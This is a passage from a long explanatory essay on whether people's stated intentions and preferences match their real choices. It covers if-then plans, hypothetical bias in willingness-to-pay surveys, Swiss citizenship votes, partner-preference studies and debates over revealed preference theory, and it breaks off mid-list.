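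People also forget what they intended to do. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, young, healthy participants had to wait five seconds before carrying out an intention. 8% forgot, and 24% did when they had to divide their attention. Other people never take the preparatory steps, such as buying the condoms they intend to use, and some avoid checking their progress. These failures don't suggest that the intention was insincere.

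Two findings fit the press secretary view better. Intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than those based on a person's own beliefs about the results, which is what we would expect if people sometimes adopt plans to satisfy an audience. People are also less likely to carry out an intention that would support a flattering identity if somebody else has noticed it. Sheeran and Webb's explanation is that being noticed already makes them feel entitled to the identity. For example, a man who tells his colleagues that he is taking up serious cooking may feel like a serious cook because of their reaction, before he has cooked anything.

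The strongest evidence that many failures happen in the execution comes from studies of if-then plans, also called implementation intentions. A person picks an opportunity or an obstacle and decides in advance how to respond to it: "If I get off the train before seven, then I will buy onions at the station." In the usual experiment, as Baumeister and colleagues describe it, everyone already accepts that the action is worth doing, but only one group specifies when and where they will do it. In Gollwitzer and Sheeran's meta-analysis of 94 studies, people who made such plans did better than people who only formed an intention, by 0.65 standard deviations on average.

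Plans that set a time and place for acting appear to work by making the opportunity easier to notice and by linking it to a response, so the person doesn't have to deliberate again. They have helped people remember medication, stop procrastinating and resist temptations. It is hard to see why such plans would help people who fail to act on their stated intentions if those people had never really intended to act.

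If all 60 intenders in the earlier example made if-then plans, and the plans worked as well as in the average study, about 47 would act instead of 32, which would eliminate just over half of the 28 failures. This estimate uses a standard conversion from standard deviations to odds. It is probably too high, because the 94 studies cover many different tasks, some much easier than changing one's diet, and Gollwitzer and Sheeran are leading advocates of the method they were reviewing. Making a plan might also strengthen people's commitment, or let them guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

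If-then plans are also a problem for a strict version of step 1, because a sentence people say to themselves changes what they do days later. In *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2013) allow for this while keeping much of the press secretary view. They accept that people often don't know why they acted, and they think conscious thought developed largely for communication. But they argue that it shapes behaviour indirectly, by rehearsing future situations and passing the results to the systems that act.

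The same influence can work against an intention. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which people who felt torn between what they wanted to do and what they thought they should do found justifications for indulging themselves, and these could undermine their plans. In that case, "I've had a hard day" comes before the takeaway and helps to bring it about, rather than just explaining a decision that some other system had already made. This is true whether the man has given in to weakness or revised his preference.

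## Stated preferences against real choices: money and partners

Stated intentions predict action moderately well, but an intention is a plan, and step 4 is about wants. To test step 4 directly, researchers need to compare what people say they want with a separate measure of the same want. Economists can compare what a person says she would pay for something with what she does pay. Psychologists can compare her description of an ideal partner with her feelings about people she has met.

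The kind of error matters as well as its size, because different explanations predict different errors. If people present their wants favourably, as the press secretary view implies, they should overstate the ones that others admire. If they don't know what they want, their errors should go in both directions, and irrelevant details of the question should change their answers. If they know their tastes but fail to imagine the real situation, they should neglect whatever is hard to picture while filling in a questionnaire, such as an emptier bank account or how somebody smells.

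### What would you pay for a wetland?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* gives public roads and national defence as examples. Governments provide most of these goods, so there is no market price to show what people think they are worth.

The usual substitute is contingent valuation, which *Hypothetical bias* (Foster and Burrows) describes as a survey procedure for estimating what households would pay for programmes that improve or protect the environment. A common version uses a single yes-or-no question, which economists treat as a hypothetical referendum (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*). For example, a survey might ask whether you would vote to restore a wetland if it added £30 a year to your taxes, and ask other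 respondents the same question with £10 or £60. If 80% say yes at £10, 50% at £30 and 20% at £60, the typical household seems willing to pay about £30.

These households are never billed, so their answers alone can't measure hypothetical bias, which is the difference between what they say they would pay and what they do pay when the choice is real. Measuring it also requires data on real payments.

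### A bid that rewards honesty

For something that people can buy individually, researchers can use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The contestants who estimated their own test results for money used a version of it. Suppose Ben, who said a cooking box was worth £12 to him but would really pay £6, writes down the most he would pay. The researcher then draws a price at random, say between £0 and £20. If the price is no higher than Ben's bid, he buys the box at that price; otherwise, he buys nothing.

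Suppose Ben bids £12 and the researcher draws £10. He must pay £10 for a box worth £6 to him, so he loses £4. If he bids £3 and the draw is £4, he misses the chance to get a £6 box for £4. A bid of £6 avoids both mistakes, whatever the draw. This works because his bid decides whether he buys but not what he pays, so he can't get a discount by bidding low.

As with the contestants' estimates, though, small errors cost very little. If every price between £0 and £20 is equally likely, bidding £12 costs Ben 90p on average, but bidding £7 costs him only 2.5p. The procedure gives him a reason to be honest but doesn't ensure that he works out his exact value.

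Researchers can't sell a restored wetland to one household, because the neighbours would benefit too. They can ask for real donations instead, but someone who values the wetland at £30 may give £5 and hope that others pay for the rest. In that case, some of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they give arises because the donation understates how much they value the wetland.

### Three times too much, or a third

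In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. Their data covered both what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) included only studies of willingness to pay that used the same method for hypothetical and real values. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was only 1.35.

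The figure in later reviews also depends on how researchers combine the results. Kanya et al. (2019) found that stated amounts were 3.2 times real ones on average, but 1.79 times when they pooled the studies statistically. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which updated the earlier meta-analyses with a much larger set of results, found that stated amounts were twice real ones.

| Review | Results combined | Stated amount divided by real amount |
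|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 174, from 29 studies | about 3 (average) |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83, from 28 studies | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya et al. | not comparable | 3.2 (average), 1.79 (pooled) |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462, from 87 studies | about 2 |

The reviews disagree partly because a few studies found enormous ratios. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi mention 35 observations with ratios from 0.75 to 26. Suppose five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.8 and 10. Their average is just over 3 and their median is 1.35, so a reader could take either figure as the main result. The median is a better guide to an ordinary study, though the higher average shows how badly a survey can go wrong.

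Differences in method also account for some of the gap. Kanya et al. noticed important differences between how researchers had collected the hypothetical values and the real ones. If a survey asks about £30 a year in tax and the real test asks for a single donation, the two figures would differ even if everybody were truthful.

### Why the amounts are too high

Pure ignorance should make answers too low about as often as too high. In one well-known collection, 34 of 39 results were too high, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

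People probably misstate what they would pay partly because they don't know. Burone and Leitner (2025) asked three groups of people online what they would pay for better health. Each person answered two yes-or-no questions about specific amounts, and the first amount differed between the groups. When the researchers then asked for an exact figure, the first amount considerably affected the answers. An arbitrary number wouldn't sway someone who already knew what better health was worth to her. The error also doesn't make people look better, so it is hard to blame on a press secretary.

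Impression management could explain why people overstate what they would pay to protect wetlands, since caring about nature is admirable. It is a less natural explanation when they overstate what they would pay for consumer goods. According to *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, people overstate more for expensive products and specialty goods. Some of these may be things people like to be seen wanting. But poor imagination would produce the same pattern, because it is easier to picture owning an expensive bicycle than to picture what you would give up to pay for it.

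Some respondents may also know what they would pay and lie about it. A respondent who wants the wetland, thinks the survey might influence the government and doesn't expect to receive the bill has a good reason to say yes to any price.

Researchers have tried several remedies. One is "cheap talk", a script that tells people before they answer that respondents usually overstate what they would pay. It mainly helps people who weren't thinking about their budget. Another is to ask people how certain they are and count only the confident yeses, which removes people who were guessing. The evidence that such methods work is mixed. Kanya et al. found no consistent pattern in how different experimental protocols affected the gap. In Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, the economist Jerrod Penn says earlier studies have cast doubt on whether such techniques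 are useful.

A cruder solution is to divide every answer by two, as an American government panel on contingent valuation once suggested. That would be about right on average, but the ratios of stated to real values in Kanya et al.'s review ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. Halving would leave one study's estimate at about a third of the real value and another's at nearly six times it.

### Do the rankings survive?

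If everyone named double the price they would really pay, a survey like the one in which Ana, Ben and Cara priced the cooking box would still rank people correctly. The meta-analyses can't show whether this happens, because they compare averages. When one group answers hypothetically and a different group pays, nobody can check whether the people who named higher prices would also pay more.

Rankings of products are more doubtful, because people overstate the value of some products more than others, as Ana, Ben and Cara did with the box but not the takeaway. The ranking will usually still be correct if someone values the products very differently.

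### Voting on the neighbours

Swiss citizenship referendums provided an unusually good test of rankings. From 1970 until 2003, according to MIT News, many municipalities let citizens vote on which immigrants would receive citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then voted yes or no in secret. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013) used these votes because survey answers have almost no consequences for the person who gives them. Other things being equal, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to succeed.

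In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters said that country of origin should not count, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). Most of them may have meant it, even though the share of "no" votes was 15 to 19 percentage points higher for Turkish applicants than for otherwise identical Dutch ones. If the other 12% all voted against Turkish applicants and for Dutch ones, while everyone else ignored origin, the gap would be 12 points. Only about a third of voters typically took part, so a committed minority that turned out in large numbers could account for most or all of the actual gap.

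In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested whether a better survey could have predicted the votes. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens of the municipalities that had held these referendums. Each person judged invented applicants on ten screens. The applicants' sex, origin, age, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and degree of integration varied at random, so the researchers could calculate how much each attribute affected people's decisions and compare that with the attribute's effect in the real votes.

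The researchers tried five formats. Some respondents saw one applicant at a time and others saw two. Some read a paragraph about the applicant, much like the original leaflet, and others read a table laid out like a CV. In the "forced choice" format, respondents had to pick one of two applicants.

| Format | Average error in an attribute's effect (percentage points) | Correlation with predictions based on real votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
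|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | .75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | .58 | not possible |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | .49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | .49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | .44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | .23 | not possible |

The best survey format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants almost exactly, although more than ten years had passed since the votes. It also ranked the real applicants fairly well. But it predicted a rejection rate of about 21%, when the true rate was 37%. So the survey was much better at predicting which applicants voters favoured than how many they would accept.

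People accepted too many applicants, perhaps because welcoming an immigrant looks generous. But people who wanted to look tolerant should also have hidden their bias about origin, and in the best format they revealed it. They may have felt safer doing so because an applicant's age or schooling could always have explained a rejection.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that many people weren't trying. Accepting everyone takes no thought, and it was most common in the formats that showed one applicant at a time, which also underestimated the penalty for origin. People who compared two applicants spent about 60% longer deciding but didn't complain more about the survey's length. Lack of effort may not explain the whole difference, though. If it did, the penalty should have been about a third smaller in the worst format than in the best, because 28% of people rejected somebody in the worst format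 and 44% did in the best. Instead, the penalty was too small to distinguish from zero, although a smaller effect is also harder to detect.

The university sample shows that it matters whom a survey asks. In a separate experiment, students and staff in Zurich didn't penalise Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants, but they did penalise Germans and Austrians. They may have been entirely honest about what they wanted, but the researchers could learn little from them about how villagers had voted.

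### Ideals and speed dates

Research on partners allows a similar comparison. In Eastwick and Finkel's *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited* (2008), people described their ideal partner before meeting potential partners at a speed-dating event. The researchers then followed their romantic lives for a month.

Before the event, men said they cared more than women did about looks, and women said they cared more about earning power. Neither difference appeared in their reactions to real people. According to Medical Xpress (2008), being attractive helped men and women equally, and so did being a good earner, though to a lesser extent. People's individual ideals also didn't predict whom they desired at the event. A woman who said ambition mattered a great deal to her was no more drawn to ambitious men than a woman who said it didn't. Eastwick and Finkel related this to Nisbett and Wilson's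 work and suggested that people may not know what influences their romantic judgments.

In another speed-dating study, *Gender Differences in Mate Selection*, Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues (2006) found that men did respond more to looks than women did, while women gave more weight to intelligence and race. Men also didn't value a woman's intelligence or ambition when it exceeded their own, which few men are likely to write on a questionnaire.

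Kurzban and Weeden (2007), two of the writers who popularised the press secretary comparison, analysed data on more than 10,000 customers of a commercial speed-dating company. Customers' advertised preferences predicted which events they chose to attend. This counts against the extreme version of step 4, which implies that such statements predict nothing.

### Wanting a trait and liking a person

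These results are easier to reconcile if wanting a trait in the abstract is different from responding to somebody who has it. Suppose a woman says she wants a man who cooks. On a dating site she picks profiles that mention cooking, so her stated want predicts her choice. Then one of these men cooks her an excellent dinner but talks over her all evening. She doesn't want to see him again, though she may still want a man who cooks.

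A 2014 meta-analysis by Eastwick and others supports this distinction. It covered speed-dating studies and studies of people's feelings about their current partners. In UT Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences in face-to-face mate preferences* (2013), Eastwick says that looks matter more to men than to women when people judge potential partners they have never met, such as those in dating profiles. The difference disappeared once people had met face to face.

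Evolutionary psychologists had long predicted that men and women would differ in these ways, and several disputed the conclusion. In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, Li, Yong and colleagues defend a model in which the two sexes like largely the same things but prioritize different ones. On this model, the results depend on who attends. If every man at a student event can expect a decent job, a woman who would never consider a man without one has no chance to show it. ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* reports that the researchers' experiments found the traditional differences in live choices.

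This is a good objection to evidence from a speed-dating event full of similar students. It applies less clearly to studies of current partners, who are more varied, though people in those studies have already rejected partners they found unacceptable.

Both sides of this dispute mainly argue about averages for men and women. Whether a person's ideals predict their own feelings is a separate question, and more relevant to step 4. Men and women could respond equally to looks on average, and each person could still know how much looks mattered to them.

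### Ten thousand people in 43 countries

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, tested this on 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages. They committed to their analysis methods before collecting data because earlier researchers had used different methods and reached different conclusions.

Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, from 1 to 11. They also rated how well the same traits described their current partner or, if they were single, the real person they would most like to be with. They then answered six questions about their feelings for that person, such as whether they were romantically interested and would turn to that person first with a problem.

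The simplest analysis correlates each person's 35 ideals with the 35 ratings of their partner, then tests whether people with a closer match have stronger romantic feelings. People whose match is one standard deviation closer score .37 standard deviations higher on romantic feeling. But almost everybody wants an honest and loyal partner, so anyone who thinks well of their partner will appear to have found their ideal.

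To remove this problem, the researchers subtracted the average rating for each trait before calculating the match. For example, a woman might rate loyalty at 10 and religiousness at 8. The averages are 10.1 and 4.8, so her rating is about average for loyalty but well above average for religiousness. After the subtraction, her match depends much more on whether her partner is unusually religious than on whether he is loyal. Measured this way, the effect was .19. It fell to .11 after the researchers also accounted for how well the partner fitted the average person's ideal, which had an effect of .34.

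What people in general want predicts how a woman feels about her partner better than what she says she wants. A woman who says she wants somebody kind and loyal is probably right, but so is nearly everyone else who says it, so her answer does little to distinguish her from them.

The researchers also tested whether each trait matters more to people who say they want it. On average it did, but only slightly. For a typical trait, a partner who scored one standard deviation higher received a romantic rating .27 standard deviations higher. This difference was .31 for people whose stated desire for the trait was one standard deviation above average, and .23 for people one standard deviation below. A researcher would need about 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, which may be why the much smaller speed-dating study found nothing.

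Religion was the clearest exception. Overall, having a religious partner hardly affected people's feelings (an effect of .04). But with that as a rough baseline, the effect was about .17 for people who strongly wanted a religious partner and about −.09 for people who strongly didn't. People disagreed about religion more than about any other trait, and they seem to have known whether they wanted a religious partner.

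Perhaps stated ideals predict so little because people respond to most traits in similar ways. The researchers could check this because participants had also rated three other people they knew. Differences between participants in how much each trait mattered to them explained about 3% of the variation in romantic feeling, and never more than 5%. So even perfectly accurate stated ideals could have explained only a little, but the ideals participants gave explained just 0.2% or so (the square of .04). The two figures come from different analyses and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people know only a small part of what makes their own tastes distinctive.

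### Which came first?

People in happy relationships might adjust their ideals to match the partner they already have. Eastwick and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Between the surveys, 189 people who had been single found a partner. The ideals they had stated while single predicted their feelings about the new partner as well as existing couples' ideals did, with an effect of .24 in both groups. These people can't have copied their ideals from a relationship that hadn't started, so this is the best evidence in the study that stated ideals can predict later feelings.

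For the 687 people who stayed single, however, the ideals they had stated earlier were unrelated to their feelings about the person they most desired (.01). Single people in the worldwide survey had shown an effect of .19, but they answered everything in one sitting, and some may have had a particular person in mind when they described their ideal.

People can also adjust their view of a partner to fit their ideals, for example by deciding that he is ambitious. Education is harder to reinterpret, because a partner either has a degree or doesn't. The effect of wanting an educated partner was .06, no smaller than the effect for the average trait, so wishful perception probably didn't create the modest effects in the main study.

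### Overrated listeners and underrated lovers

Eastwick and colleagues also compared how much people in general said they wanted each trait with how much it seemed to matter. They calculated a revealed preference for each trait as the slope of a line relating people's ratings of their partner on that trait to their romantic feelings. For attractiveness the slope was .42, so someone who rated her partner one standard deviation more attractive tended to score .42 standard deviations higher on romantic feeling. For confidence the slope was .18. The researchers then ranked the 35 traits twice, once by these slopes and once by how desirable people had said the traits were.

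| Trait | Rank by what people said | Rank by link with their feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| Supportive | 3 | 3 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| Nice body | 26 | 16 |

The two rankings of all 35 traits correlate at about .85, partly because the list included traits such as "disorganised", which almost nobody wants. As a group, then, people are good judges of what matters in a partner, but they overrate patience and listening and underrate physical attraction.

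However, the second ranking can't simply be taken as true, because being in love may make people think that their partner is a good lover and smells nice, rather than the other way round. Participants also reported their own feelings and described their partners, so the study compares one kind of self-report with another rather than with actual choices. The speed-dating studies that recorded whom people chose are closer to what step 5 recommends.

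With those reservations, the errors about looks are what we would expect from a press secretary, since wanting a good listener sounds better than wanting a nice body. Poor imagination could also explain them. Someone filling in a questionnaire can easily think of reasons to want patience, but can't feel attraction to a face or a smell that isn't there. Both explanations would apply to most of the traits in the table, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

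Women said that a partner's earning potential mattered to them considerably more than men did, by 0.71 standard deviations, but its link with romantic feeling was almost identical for the two sexes (.28 for women and .27 for men). Women ranked ambition, financial security and a good job about four places higher than those traits' links with romantic feeling justified, and men ranked them about four places too low. Women gain little admiration by exaggerating how much they care about a man's money, so their error doesn't look like spin. They may have relied on the common belief that women want good providers, much as a neutral interpreter would.

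## What a choice reveals, and what it does not

Eastwick and colleagues could only compare what people said they wanted in a partner with what they said they felt about one. According to step 5 of the press secretary argument, researchers should avoid this problem by measuring choices. Economists have tried this since the 1930s, and their critics have found several ways it can go wrong.

### Samuelson's rule

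Economists used to explain purchases by utility, a number for how much satisfaction something gave the buyer. Nobody could measure utility, and the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a purchase gave the most utility is that someone made it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to remove utility from the theory and start from rules about observable choices.

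Economists now call his central rule the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she must not buy B at another time when she could afford A. Here is a shopper who breaks it:

| | Prices | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Onions £1, mushrooms £2 | 2 onions, 4 mushrooms | £10 | £8 |
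| Week 2 | Onions £2, mushrooms £1 | 4 onions, 2 mushrooms | £10 | £8 |

Each week she spent £10 on one basket when she could have bought the other for £8. Her first choice implies that she prefers the basket with more mushrooms, and her second implies the opposite, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

Changing what you buy doesn't in itself break the rule. Suppose she had bought more of whichever was cheaper each week: four onions and three mushrooms in week 1, and three onions and four mushrooms in week 2. Each basket would have cost £10 when she bought it, but the other would have cost £11.

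The shopper in the table buys more of whichever vegetable costs more. She may think that a higher price means better quality, or a friend who loves mushrooms may have stayed with her in week 1. Her receipts show that something other than a fixed ranking and a budget affected her choices, but not what it was.

The weak axiom applies to two baskets at a time, so someone could obey it and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a rule against such circles and showed that a shopper who obeys it buys as if she were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use functions like these to predict choices they haven't observed.

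A man who spends his whole food budget on takeaways every week, whatever onions cost, never breaks these rules. His purchases fit a ranking with takeaways at the top, but they would fit it equally well whether he loved takeaways, had a broken cooker or ordered from habit.

### Why watch rather than ask?

People give something up when they choose. Ben loses nothing by telling a survey that the cooking box is worth double its real value to him, but he would lose money if he paid that much. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) describes dinner guests who keep eating cashews while saying that they would like to stop. To a strict believer in revealed preference, their words show only that they prefer eating cashews while complaining to eating cashews while chatting about the weather.

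Choices also leave records, such as till receipts and the official turnout lists that Rogers and Aida used. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and the people who made the choices can't change them afterwards to look better.

The press secretary view adds another reason. If the systems that produce speech don't make the decisions, a choice is evidence from the systems that do. However, people also choose in front of audiences. Hanson's guess that 80% of human behaviour makes sense as signalling covers what people do, not just what they say. If he is anywhere near right, a man who orders a salad on a first date may be managing his image with the order as much as with the conversation, and the price of the salad does little to stop him. So step 3 is a reason to prefer private or expensive choices, and many choices are neither.

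### Economics without psychology

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended relying on choices alone. They accepted that economists could use ideas from psychology to build a model, as the blog Noahpinion (2015) points out. They objected to testing the model with brain scans and similar evidence, and to replacing choice with something like happiness as the measure of welfare.

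They argued that economic models are meant to explain only choices, so other kinds of evidence can't confirm or refute them. For example, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they wrote that risk aversion, which economists measure by how much someone would give up to avoid a gamble, "cannot be identified through a physiological examination". They also argued that economists need to decide between two models only if the models predict different choices, in which case economists can observe the choices to see which model is right.

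According to a 2006 post on Econlib, this is partly right, because two fields that study totally different things can't contradict each other, just as a discovery about cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the post's complaint is that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

That matters for step 5. Beck distinguishes the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. If preferences are patterns of choice, then we can't go wrong by inferring preferences from choices, and the man who orders takeaways prefers them. But we wanted to know whether he wishes he were cooking, and we can't find that out by redefining "prefer". Step 5 works only if choices are good evidence of wants in the ordinary sense, which people can have without acting on them.

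The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended revealed preference more recently and more cautiously. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to treat "coffee before an important meeting" and "coffee on an ordinary day" as different options. Thoma doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences in their heads. This woman likes coffee and wants to be calm, and the detailed ranking is the economist's summary of what she does.

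Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, therefore recommends that economists first describe the patterns in people's choices, then ask what mental states best explain them. Economists can take the first step without taking sides about psychology, and can use the same methods however people make their decisions. This division is sensible, but it isn't much help to anyone who wants to learn what people want from their choices instead of by asking them. The dispute about self-report is over what people want, and Thoma leaves that question to the second step.

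Beck uses the same woman to show why an economist might need that second part even to predict choices. Suppose the economist observes her only on mornings without a meeting. He will conclude that she always prefers coffee, which will fit every choice he has recorded, but he will be wrong on the morning of her next meeting. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that he should wait and correct his model when she orders tea. But if he runs the café and has to decide tonight what to stock, he would do better to ask her.

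### Poison, apples and elections

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer can't work out what someone prefers without knowing what they believe. If a man drinks a glass of poison because he believes it is wine, his choice doesn't show that he wanted to be poisoned. Similarly, someone might order from their second-favourite curry house because they wrongly think their favourite has stopped delivering.

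*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but denies that this defeats the theory, because they can describe the options as the person saw them. On this approach, the man chose "a glass of wine" over "no wine", and his choice reveals a preference between those. According to Beck's account of Thoma's proposal, the description should also include any feature that would change the person's choice if he believed it was present. Economists can therefore leave out the colour of the glass if it makes no difference to him, but they can't leave out "contains poison".

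Beck replies that a feature changes a person's choice because the person cares about it, so an economist who works out which features to include has been investigating that person's motives, even if the economist doesn't call it that. Thoma could answer that an experimenter can vary one feature at a time and record what changes, without any theory of motives. That would work for a single feature such as the colour of a glass, but a choice has countless features, and the experimenter needs some idea of what matters to people before deciding which ones to vary.

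To infer what a person wanted from a choice, we also need to know what the person believed. Other behaviour can help. If the man poured the drink from a wine bottle and offered some to his wife, he probably thought it was wine. But that conclusion assumes he didn't want to kill her, so it relies on a guess about his wants, which are what we were trying to find out. Offering him a bet on what is in the glass wouldn't solve the problem, because a man who meant to die would have little reason to care about winning. When the behaviour is as ordinary as ordering a curry, usually only the person who did it can tell us what he believed, and people have little reason to distort an answer like "I thought they'd stopped delivering".

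The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people also follow norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing changes when another apple is added, which breaks the general form of Samuelson's rule, but her behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last one.

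An economist can make a guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple". Instead of asking her about it, he could leave her alone with the bowl and see what she does. But some norms apply even when nobody is watching, so if she still leaves the apple, he can't tell from her choice whether she wasn't hungry or was saving it for her host.

Hausman also objects that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter cares who wins an election, but she chooses only how to vote. Her vote helps to predict her next one only if we know which policies or personal qualities attracted her. A researcher might work this out from a long enough record of her votes, but most people vote only every few years, on a ballot that combines dozens of policies. To learn how she feels about one policy, the researcher will have to ask her.

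### Defaults, complexity and inexperience

Even when people know the facts and face no awkward social rule, they may choose something that doesn't serve their interests. In 2008 John Beshears and colleagues listed circumstances that should make us doubt whether a choice reflects what someone really prefers. As Špecián summarises them, the person may have accepted a default, faced a complex choice, had little experience of it, or been influenced by marketing. The list also includes choices between the present and the future, which raise the separate problem of choices that people regret or resist.

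Defaults show how little some choices reveal. Suppose an employer automatically enrols half its new staff in a pension scheme and makes the other half fill in a form to join. A year later, 90% of the first group are in the scheme, but only 10% of the second. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, about 10% of staff would join either way, 10% would stay out either way, and the remaining 80% keep whichever default they were given. A researcher who saw only the first group would conclude that nearly everybody wanted a pension.

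The employer could learn more by removing the default and making everyone tick "yes" or "no". This would still be a real choice, since people who ticked "yes" would have money taken from their pay. It would also be a question, and the employer would have to trust people's answers more than their earlier behaviour.

To infer what people wanted from a complex choice, we need to know what they thought they were choosing. Suppose a woman picks one of 40 insurance policies when another on the list costs less and covers more. She can't have wanted to pay extra for less cover. If she switches after seeing the two policies side by side, she had probably missed the better one, and we have learned this without asking her. If she doesn't switch, she may have a reason that the comparison leaves out, such as a bad experience with the cheaper company, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her.

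Inexperience is harder to correct. Someone who buys coffee every day can learn from a bad cup, but few people get to practise buying a house or choosing an operation. One solution is to rely on the choices of people who know more. Špecián objects that training changes how wine tastes to an expert, as well as what she knows about it, so her favourite bottle may be wasted on a beginner who can barely tell red from white. We could instead ask the beginner how much he expects to enjoy a wine, then ask how much he enjoyed it after he has drunk it. If the two answers differ, his inexperience probably mattered, which we could not have learned from his purchase alone.

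Špecián's broader complaint is that hardly any choices would pass all of these tests if we applied them strictly. Complexity and experience are also matters of degree, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much experience is enough. This is a problem both for officials who want to correct people's mistakes and for anyone who wants to judge self-report against choices, because someone has to decide which choices qualify and can't do so from the choices alone.

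### The price of a dangerous job

Governments need to know how much people would pay for safety, and one method is to look at the wages of people with dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays £700 a year more. If 10,000 people do the dangerous job, we would expect one extra death a year, and together they receive an extra £7 million for accepting the risk. Economists would therefore value preventing one death at £7 million.

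Abdel Haq and colleagues doubt that we can use such wages to learn what most people want, because the people who take dangerous jobs are not typical. If a firm has ten dangerous posts and a hundred applicants, it only has to pay enough to attract the ten who mind the danger least. The other ninety might have wanted much more than £700, but the wage does not reflect that.

People also judge small changes in risk badly, so the same wage and accident statistics can fit very different values. If the workers in the example believe that the extra risk is 1 in 2,000, which is much higher than the real risk, accepting £700 implies a value of only £1.4 million. If they believe it is 1 in 50,000, the figure is £35 million.

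The two jobs also always differ in ways other than risk. The dangerous one may be outdoors, at night or far from home, and some of the extra £700 may be compensation for that. Researchers can correct for these differences by collecting better information about the jobs, which would let them see how wages respond when only the risk changes. But they would still have to ask the workers what risk they thought they were taking. There is also no wage to observe for people who would never apply for such a job.

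Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore asked a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long and ending in the person's death. They varied the age at death at random between 60 and 90, and household income by up to a third above or below a typical figure for the person's job. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The answers of 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population, show how much income people say they would give up for a longer life. Respondents did not have to judge a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the sample included people who would never work on an oil rig.

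These are stated preferences, though, because nobody got the life they picked. People might care less about money in a hypothetical choice than when they are actually being paid, just as they overstate what they would pay for a wetland. The wages come from real decisions, but the people who made them are unusual and may have misjudged the risk. The people who chose between the stories were ordinary and had the facts in front of them. If the two methods gave similar values, that would be better evidence than either alone, since their errors have different causes.

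### When everyone else's choice decides yours

A person's options often depend on what other people do. Stafford retells a 1970 example from the economist George Akerlof. Some used cars are reliable and others have hidden faults. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a reliable car or $10,000 for a faulty one, and the sellers would accept those prices. But she can't tell the cars apart. If she thinks that half are faulty and offers $12,000, the owners of the reliable cars refuse to sell. That leaves only faulty cars, so she offers $10,000 and gets one. She has freely bought the car she didn't want, and an observer looking only at sales wouldn't learn that she would have paid $4,000 more for a better one.

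An inspection could fix both the market and this inference. Once buyers can tell the cars apart, they will pay more for the reliable ones, and their purchases will reveal that preference.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have applied a similar idea to social media. A person may keep using a platform because everybody she knows is on it, and still be willing to pay to have it removed for everyone, herself included. Suppose a student would demand £40 to give up her account while her friends kept theirs, because she would miss the parties they arrange there. She would also pay £10 for the whole university to lose the platform. Her ranking is then:

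1. Nobody uses the platform.
2. Everybody uses it, including her.
3. Everybody uses it except her.

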